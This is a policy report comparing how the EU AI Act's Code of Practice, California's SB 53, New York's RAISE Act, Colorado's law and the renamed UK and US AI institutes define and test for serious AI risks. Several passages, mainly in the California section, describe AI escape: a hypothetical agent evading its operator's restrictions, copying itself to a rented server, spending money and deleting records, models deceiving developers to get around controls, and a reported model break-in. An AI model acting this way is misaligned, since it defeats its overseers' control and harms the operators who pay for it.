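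Electricity use has the weakest case. Training a more capable model usually takes more computing power, and the Act itself uses computing power as a rough measure of capability. But the power consumption is a cost of building and running the model, and a mediocre model with a billion users can consume more than a brilliant one with few. Its effect on the market is also hard to see when each signatory assesses only its own models. Suppose that a developer uses 50 gigawatt-hours to train a model and 500 more each year to serve its European customers. The EU uses very roughly 2,500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so the model's share in its first year would be:

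550 GWh ÷ 2,500,000 GWh ≈ 0.02%

If the developer trained the model in Texas, even less of the burden would fall on Europe. All data centers together could have a significant effect on power prices or emissions, but the Code has no step for adding up the effects of different models. Samwald and colleagues mention energy use elsewhere, as one of the trends, along with computing power and data, that signatories can forecast when they gather information about risks. Those forecasts serve as background for judging how AI is developing.

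| Harm | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Significant impact on the EU market | Can spread along the value chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable | Yes |
| Job loss | Only for work that weaker models cannot do | Yes, if large | Yes |
| Electricity use | Probably not | Doubtful for a single model | Doubtful |

Environmental harm reappears in the rules on serious incidents, where none of these conditions applies. Signatories must send the AI Office a first report within 15 days of learning that a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to serious harm to the environment, health or property, or to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is 10 days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying itself out of secure storage), and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of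 critical infrastructure. The duty covers a model that contributes to a chemical spill but is much less likely to cover a data center's everyday emissions. Unlawful discrimination could also trigger a report, so a signatory may have to report a harm that it was entitled to leave out of its risk assessment.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Most of the public argument concerned the March draft. Later that month, eight people who had negotiated the Act, seven for the European Parliament and one for the Council, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They came from parties of the left, center and right, and they objected that the Code made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", which they said had never been the intention of their agreement. They argued that the capability test helps decide which models are subject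 to the rules, and that the provider of any such model must then assess any significant risk to the interests named in Article 3(65), whether or not the risk is connected to advanced capabilities.

Sixteen organizations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation, sent Virkkunen a second letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). It quotes an explainer in which the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a framework "many companies are already using". The letter argues that companies' existing frameworks are a poor model, because all but one of those the chairs cited fail to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material. It also rejects the idea that such risks arise mainly in finished products, because developers choose the training data and fine-tune the model,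 and the companies that buy access to it can't undo those choices.

In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) give the example of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. R1 fell below the computing threshold by its maker's account, but the Commission could still designate it because of its many users. They argue that the March draft would not have required DeepSeek to address the harmful bias and disinformation that testers found in the model. They also point out that Recital 110 of the Act, which explains systemic risk and mentions bias, discrimination and privacy, comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima code of conduct, an international agreement on advanced AI.

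These critics have ties to one another, so their documents are not fully independent. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, which signed the civil society letter, and Harris signed it too. Caroli was an adviser to Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act and signed the negotiators' letter.

The most detailed criticism is CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Much of it examines the chairs' claim that other laws deal better with these risks. CDT goes through them one by one:

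- The parts of the AI Act that protect fundamental rights mostly apply to finished AI systems. A system can use a model with systemic risk without being high-risk itself. If it is high-risk, its provider only has to deal with risks that it can reduce through the system's design or by providing information, and it usually can't redesign somebody else's model. Only public bodies and some private ones have to assess the effect on fundamental rights.
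- The General Data Protection Regulation covers some models and not others, depending on whether they count as anonymous, and European data protection authorities decide this case by case.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers a few designated "gatekeeper" companies and includes no assessment of fundamental rights.

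For example, a recruitment tool might be built on a frontier model that has learned to rate one group's writing as less competent. The toolmaker can check the tool's results for bias and adjust them, but it can't retrain the model. The model's developer can, but the March draft didn't clearly require it to check for such bias. This gap has widened since CDT wrote, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The "other parts of the AI Act" that the chairs relied on are therefore not yet in force for these tools.

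Some of CDT's other claims are weaker. The appendix to the March draft includes the environment among its examples, though CDT says the draft omits environmental risks altogether. CDT and its allies also exaggerate how optional the appendix was. Under Measure II.3.1, signatories "shall" select other systemic risks that they can reasonably foresee, provided these are specific to high-impact capabilities. The exaggeration is partly understandable, since the chairs themselves wrote of additional risks that providers "may choose to assess".

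CDT cited the 2025 edition of Bengio's report, which classed privacy and environmental risks as systemic. The citation was fair at the time, but the report uses "systemic" more loosely than the Act does and has since dropped its sections on both risks.

Industry wanted a lighter Code, although its public statements seldom discuss the list of risks. The argument most relevant to the list comes from *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register. It argues that model providers should only have to evaluate and mitigate risks in ways that they can carry out on the model itself, because the Act already has rules for the systems that others build on it. This principle would tend to exclude job loss and discrimination in hiring, which both depend heavily on how customers use a model. The paper also argues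 that redundant paperwork takes engineers away from safety work.

Other groups objected to the burden of each assessment. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, told Euronews (2025) that the March draft required outside experts to assess risks before and after release, which the Act does not. In May, ten associations repeated that complaint in *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025) without mentioning the list. CCIA Europe, one of the ten, still called the burden "disproportionate" in its statement *AI Act* (2025), issued the day the final Code came out. A longer list adds to this burden because signatories repeat the scenarios, tests and estimates for each risk they identify, so a list of 12 risks would mean roughly three times as much of this work as a list of four. The industry statements do not discuss what the extra work would find, which determines whether it is worthwhile.

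Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the drafting process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". They report that a participant at a March workshop spoke of reducing the requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. The chairs' explainer also shows that ease of compliance mattered to them. This is evidence that the drafters wanted companies to sign, but it doesn't show that companies dictated the list, and industry was still complaining after the cut.

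A short list may also leave out the right risks or include the wrong ones. In comments again titled *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face welcomed the March draft's plans for regular updates but still objected to two of the four remaining categories.

### Who reads Article 3(65) better

The wording supports the drafters' reading. The definition begins with a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and the rest of it describes that same risk. The word "or" joins two ways the risk can affect the market, through the models' reach or through their harmful effects, so reach is not an alternative to the capability condition. When the negotiators quote the definition in the body of their letter, they omit its opening words and start with the list of protected interests. Those opening words would have no effect if every significant risk from a designated model were systemic.

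Judges interpret the text that the legislature adopted and give little weight to later statements by some of its members, even if those members negotiated the text and know what they meant to agree. Recital 110 is better evidence because it is part of the Act, and it mentions discrimination and privacy among the systemic risks that models could pose. But recitals help to interpret a law and cannot cancel a condition in one of its articles. The recital is consistent with discrimination being a systemic risk in only some cases.

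The negotiators' best textual argument is that Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model partly because it has many users, so it would be odd if the provider then had to assess only dangers that come from advanced capabilities. If the Commission had designated DeepSeek's R1 because of its reach, for example, the company would have had to study weapons and loss of control, but might have ignored the harm that R1's popularity made worse. This is a good reason to read "specific" generously, but not to ignore the word.

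A risk must count as "specific" if advanced capabilities make it substantially worse, even if it also exists without them. The drafters themselves cannot limit the word to risks found nowhere else, since people made chemical weapons and broke into computers long before AI, and Samwald and colleagues describe both risks in terms of lower barriers for attackers and greater damage. This test is close to the test of marginal risk, and some harm to fundamental rights meets it. CDT cites research which found that larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. That result concerns one dialect and one kind of bias, but it shows that greater capability does not always reduce discrimination. Surveillance may also meet the test, since a model that can read and connect millions of private messages lets a government do something it couldn't do with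 a weaker model.

The drafters were therefore right about the condition but wrong to move every risk to fundamental rights off the list as a group in March. Their other reason was that other laws cover the same risks, but Article 3(65) does not exclude a risk because another law deals with it. The final Code is closer to the definition than the March draft or the negotiators' letter. It requires signatories to consider all five protected interests and test each risk separately. It also adds capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk they must take into account.

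The remaining weakness is that companies apply the test to their own models. A company can decide that discrimination isn't specific to its model's capabilities and so avoid studying it. Signatories must record the key decisions in their assessments and give the record to the AI Office on request, so the safeguard depends on the office's willingness to ask. The four specified risks are also likely to shape what companies do by default. In August 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an example safety framework for an imaginary developer (METR (2025)). It draws mainly on the Code, is organized around the four risks, and leaves room for others.

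### Signatures, enforcement and revision

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and several smaller companies had signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on systemic risk. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to assess the systemic risks of any model that meets the criteria. Because it isn't bound by the Code's list, it could in principle argue for a shorter one, and the AI Office could insist on a longer one.

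The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Act, as adopted, gave the Commission the power, from August 2, 2026, to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In late 2026 that power does not yet cover every model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The companies' newer and more capable models have no such grace period.

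If the AI Office fines a company for ignoring a risk that the company did not consider systemic, the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, whose interpretation of Article 3(65) would bind both sides. Such a case against a signatory is least likely to involve the four specified risks, since signatories have already agreed to assess them. A dispute over discrimination or privacy would directly require the court to interpret the words "specific to".

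In their March draft, the chairs recommended reviewing the Code every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027. They also wanted a faster procedure for emergencies that threaten large-scale, irreversible harm. A review could add job loss to the specified risks if the drafters decided it resulted from frontier capabilities, but the new text would apply only to signatories that agreed to it. The AI Office could avoid needing their agreement by putting a list of risks in its own guidelines, as it suggested in its note to the December draft. In the guidelines, the office would explain how it reads the law to every provider, including Meta.

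## Catastrophic risk in California and New York law

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, defines a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and only if an AI model contributes to it in one of three ways. New York adopted the same definition in 2026. It covers some kinds of misuse and loss of control but excludes job loss and electricity use, however large. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no numerical thresholds, which left room for a long dispute about what it covers. Colorado passed a law against a more common harm, discrimination by automated systems, but replaced it before it took effect.

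### What counts as catastrophic

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that number. An equally dangerous model trained below California's threshold would fall outside the law. Anticipating this, the legislators required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the threshold.

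The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition sets no numerical probability. A developer can ignore far-fetched dangers and does not have to calculate the probability of the others. Its development, storage, use or deployment of the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model can be one cause among several. Because development and storage are included, a risk can count before the developer releases the model to anyone.

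The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. Deaths and serious injuries are counted together, although the synopsis of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions only "more than 50 deaths". Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

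All of this harm must arise from a "single incident", which the legislators did not define. Suppose that a model working on its own steals $150,000 from each of 10,000 companies in one week:

10,000 × $150,000 = $1.5 billion

The risk is catastrophic if the week's thefts count as one incident, but not if each is a separate incident. The law requires courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes, which favors counting the thefts as one.

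Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

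The second route requires the model to act without human supervision, so it probably excludes some deliberate misuse. If a gang tells a model to steal $1.2 billion from a bank and leaves it to work alone, the theft probably qualifies. If the gang directs every step, the most natural reading excludes the theft because a human supervised it. The legislators' findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking", so a court might read the condition less strictly. None of the three routes covers ordinary accidents. If a hospital's model miscalculates doses one night and kills 60 patients, it has not helped with a weapon or escaped anyone's control, and an honest mistake is neither murder nor assault.

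A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model's use with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### Four invented events

The definition describes risks, not events. Applying it to an event means imagining that a developer could have foreseen the event and asking whether that possibility was a catastrophic risk.

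Suppose that a telephone company replaces 40,000 call center workers, who earn an average of $45,000 a year, with a chatbot built on a frontier model:

40,000 × $45,000 = $1.8 billion a year in lost wages

The layoffs could be called a single incident because the company dismisses everyone on the same day. Future wages are probably not the workers' property. Even if they were, the layoffs would not meet the definition, no matter how many people lost their jobs, because answering customers' calls is not one of the three routes.

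If a data center serving a frontier model ran on gas turbines whose exhaust caused six early deaths a year among its neighbors, 60 people would have died after ten years. That is above the threshold, but the deaths would not have occurred in a single incident. If the turbines instead exploded and killed 60 people in one night, the deaths would meet the single-incident rule but would still be excluded, because the model itself had done nothing on the list of routes.

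In the third case, a man with no training in chemistry makes a nerve agent with a frontier model's help and releases it in a subway station, killing nine people and seriously injuring 45. The risk is catastrophic because the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon and a single incident killed or seriously injured 54 people. The law requires more than 50, so with four fewer injuries the attack would not meet the threshold. If a library book contained substantially the same instructions, the exclusion for public information would apply.

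In the last example, an AI agent gets around the restrictions set by the company that operates it, copies itself to a rented server and keeps running for a week. It spends $120,000 of the company's money on computing power and deletes records that cost $180,000 to restore. The agent has evaded a user's control, which is the third route in the definition, but the $300,000 loss is only 0.03% of the $1 billion threshold.

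| Event | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Single incident | Listed route | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Only if future wages are property | Arguably | No | No |
| Emissions | Yes, over ten years | No | No | No |
| Chemical attack | Yes, 54 people | Yes | Yes, weapons assistance | Yes |
| Escaped agent | No, $300,000 | Yes | Yes, evading control | No |

The agent's escape could still matter legally, because it may show that a larger escape is foreseeable, and the developer should then consider it when assessing the model. The developer might also have to report the escape, because the California Legislature defined "critical safety incident" separately from "catastrophic risk." Two of the four kinds of incident involve death or bodily injury, and one victim is enough. Another kind requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls,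 outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind would not cover an agent that deceived only the customer running it.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had elements of both a cyberattack and an escape. It would have been catastrophic under California law only if it had also passed the law's threshold for casualties or damage.

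### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

California's first attempt was SB 1047, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an early version whose central term was "hazardous capability", meaning that a model could enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without it. The later text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, used "critical harm" instead. This meant mass casualties or, in some cases, at least $500 million in damage. The bill did not define "mass casualties". Critical harm included attacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions, so the term covered human hackers who used the model as an adviser. It also included a "series of cyberattacks" and other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable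 severity.

Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He then asked a group of experts for a report, and Wiener based SB 53 on it.

New York's legislators passed their own Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, involving either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention. In the second case, the model's conduct also had to be equivalent to a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A hospital model that killed 100 patients through gross negligence could have qualified.

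Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls her proposal a complete rewrite, though legislative leaders strengthened it before she signed the bill in December. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's law, with the same exclusions.

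| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | $500 million or more | $1 billion or more | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of such harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
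| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offenses | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment lowered New York's casualty threshold, which by itself broadens the definition, but the single-incident rule and the short list of crimes narrow it. California also lowered its threshold, which an earlier analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave as 100 deaths.

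### What the definition requires companies to do

The definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers must write about, but neither law forbids them to create such a risk. In California, a frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework need not cover harms outside the definition, such as layoffs and emissions. The developer must also summarize its assessments whenever it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

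Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each model and report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty. For a large developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Neither law gives injured people a new right to sue, though they may have claims under other laws.

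New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law and requires large developers to fund that office. Every two years, they must also file a statement with the office that names their main owners.

California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, but the documents published under it are weak evidence of how much it has changed developers' practices. Developers may meet the reporting duty with the model descriptions they already publish, known as system cards. Anthropic supported the law, SB 53, partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and its competitors already followed. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals of incidents, and the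 attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. New York's first annual report is due in 2028.

### The case for a narrow definition

California's experts advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk AI adds compared with earlier technology such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this advice to justify the three routes. A search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. The argument is stronger for weapons than for theft, which needed no expertise before AI, although a model can now commit thefts on a much larger scale.

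A narrow definition also makes duties clearer. A lawyer can tell a developer that 40 casualties are too few to meet the threshold, whereas applying SB 1047's "comparable severity" would have required a guess. But SB 53 still leaves a good deal to guesswork because it does not define "single incident".

The other reason is political. SB 53 passed the state senate 37–0. To meet objections, its sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits and added the exclusions. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed the bill unless it changed further. They argued that a small company can build a dangerous model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and that coverage should depend on a model's risk, not its maker's revenue.

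This bargaining explains the high thresholds better than it explains why layoffs and emissions are missing. SB 1047 did not list them either, and most of the concessions concerned audits, penalties and which companies the law covered. Two large labor organizations, the California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California, supported SB 53 even though it does not address layoffs.

The definition can be criticized on the basis of the committee's own analysis, because California required reports on the harms for which the evidence was weaker. The analysis lists workforce displacement and environmental damage among the risks that have already had real-world effects, and describes loss of control and large-scale malicious harm as less established. By contrast, NIST left speculative risks out of its 2024 profile on generative AI.

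There is a case for California's focus on catastrophic risk. Disclosure is most useful when a company knows something the public doesn't, and the experts compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about lung cancer. A developer knows more than anyone else about whether its model can help make a nerve agent, but employers know more than developers about layoffs. This argument doesn't justify leaving out electricity use, because the developer has the meter readings or can get them from its data center.

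It also does not work for the 60 patients in the hospital, or for 60 people who die one at a time over a year after following a chatbot's medical advice. Those deaths would result from a frontier model's failure, and the developer might well have seen signs of that failure in testing. A definition without the three routes would include the hospital deaths. To include the deaths spread over a year, legislators would also have to drop the single-incident rule. California's approach also leaves out large-scale manipulation, which is on the EU's list of specified risks.

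### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law regulated AI in important decisions about people's access to jobs, health care, education and housing, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Companies that built or used such systems had a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The law had no casualty threshold, and a hiring tool that passes over 400 qualified women a year is the kind of case it addressed. Under SB 53, that tool would not count as a catastrophic risk however many women it passed over.

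Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations, and attempts to amend it in 2025 failed. The legislature postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026. *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that after a lawsuit in federal court, Attorney General Phillip Weiser said he would not enforce the law that summer. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, and the 2024 law never took effect.

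The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about consumers. It requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights, but it removes the duty of care. A company must tell applicants that it uses such a tool, but this law no longer requires reasonable care to ensure that the tool treats them equally. Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

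Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, and mentions the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. Supporters of the replacement did not argue that discrimination was no longer a problem. At the signing, Senate President James Coleman said he had applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied as James two weeks later and got it (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

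### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pass a statute that overrides, or pre-empts, state laws on the same subject. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but can pressure a state to drop it. In December 2025 the White House ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to reduce their federal broadband funding, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway. Colorado's legislators gave up most of their AI law while the pressure continued, though they had other reasons too.

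In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

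A suspension of state laws on AI "development" would directly affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate the companies that develop frontier models. More of Colorado's new law might survive, because it is mainly about how companies use automated tools. If Congress passed such a draft, the states could lose their rules on catastrophic risk but keep some of their rules on hiring.

By early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden the state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or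 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Under SB 53, developers can meet California's incident-reporting duty by following a federal one if the Office of Emergency Services finds it at least as strict. The law also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover emissions or layoffs, so the law does not stop cities from regulating emissions from a data center's turbines.

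## The renamed AI safety institutes and the money for research

California and New York rely on developers to assess their own models. Britain and the United States also have government institutes that test models. In 2025 both institutes changed their names, stopped working on discrimination and concentrated on misuse. Britain's institute explicitly kept loss of control as a subject. Neither institute had ever covered electricity use or job loss. The new names coincided with changes in what governments funded, but the order of events suggests that political priorities came first.

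### The original mandates

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had started earlier that year with £100 million. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Its early tests were to cover four areas:

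- help for malicious users, for example with cybercrime, chemistry and biology, disinformation campaigns or acquiring weapons
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased output, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators, copying itself or adapting to attempts to intervene

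Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that AI could change labor markets faster than any earlier technology, but none of the four areas covers employment. She mentioned energy only as a benefit, because AI might help scientists develop near-limitless clean power.

The government did act on AI's effects on society. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and had hired Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, to lead its work on societal impacts.

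The US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to carry out duties under President Biden's October executive order, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). It was a much smaller body, and Congress provided $10 million for it in 2024. The American National Standards Institute, a private organization that coordinates standards in the United States, described the institute's scope as including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights (*Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, 2024). Discrimination would fall under individual rights, but job loss and electricity use fit none of the three well.

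### The new names and scopes

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. It "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

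Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Their claims conflict with the founding document on bias, because it made biased output and systemic discrimination a priority for testing. Less may have changed on free speech, which the institute had never listed as a subject. The closest item in its original plans was disinformation, and Kyle still wanted to stop people from using AI against Britain's "institutions" and "democratic values", which could easily include disinformation campaigns.

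Kyle gave fuller reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the public expected such an institute to deal with the most serious risks, and that over the previous 18 months AI systems had become clearly better at tasks relevant to national security. The department was dealing with bias through other programs, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. Kyle also cited Bengio's 2025 report to argue that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's scope, although Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* had reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" along with bias and free speech.

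On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The center would evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

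The word "demonstrable" resembles NIST's 2024 rule excluding risks that lacked empirical evidence, and it makes loss of control harder to include. Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but gave no examples. The old institute had no regulatory power, and under Lutnick's plan national security became the main reason for testing models.

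| Harm | Britain, 2023 | Britain, from 2025 | United States, 2024 | United States, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | No | No | Not named | Not named |
| Job loss | Only in the foreword | No | Not named | Not named |
| Misuse | Yes | Yes, with more emphasis on crime | Yes, as a risk to national security and public safety | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not named, but could affect public safety | Only if "demonstrable" |
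| Discrimination | Yes | No | Yes, as a risk to individual rights | No |

Outsiders disagreed about how much the changes mattered. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told UKAuthority that the British government seemed to be turning from safety to national security. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, objected to the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that frontier models themselves threaten national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses.

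Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the American change as a move from reducing long-term risk and being accountable to the public toward speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie was right that the testing of models continued, but people who cared mainly about individual rights would not have called that the core mission.

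Chris Sestito, who heads the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* against classifying each problem as either bias or harmful content. Suppose a bank's chatbot recognizes attempted fraud when customers write in English but misses it in Bengali. This is a security flaw because thieves can exploit it, and it is also unequal treatment because Bengali speakers lose more money. An institute that tests safeguards only in English would find neither problem.

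### What the institutes do in 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can measure what a model can do for an attacker as well as how often it refuses. Some testing takes place in classified settings. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to match Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan.

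In June President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* bases the order on "new national security considerations" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in the same passage. Officials justify testing as protection against foreign and criminal threats, which lets them support it without supporting regulation.

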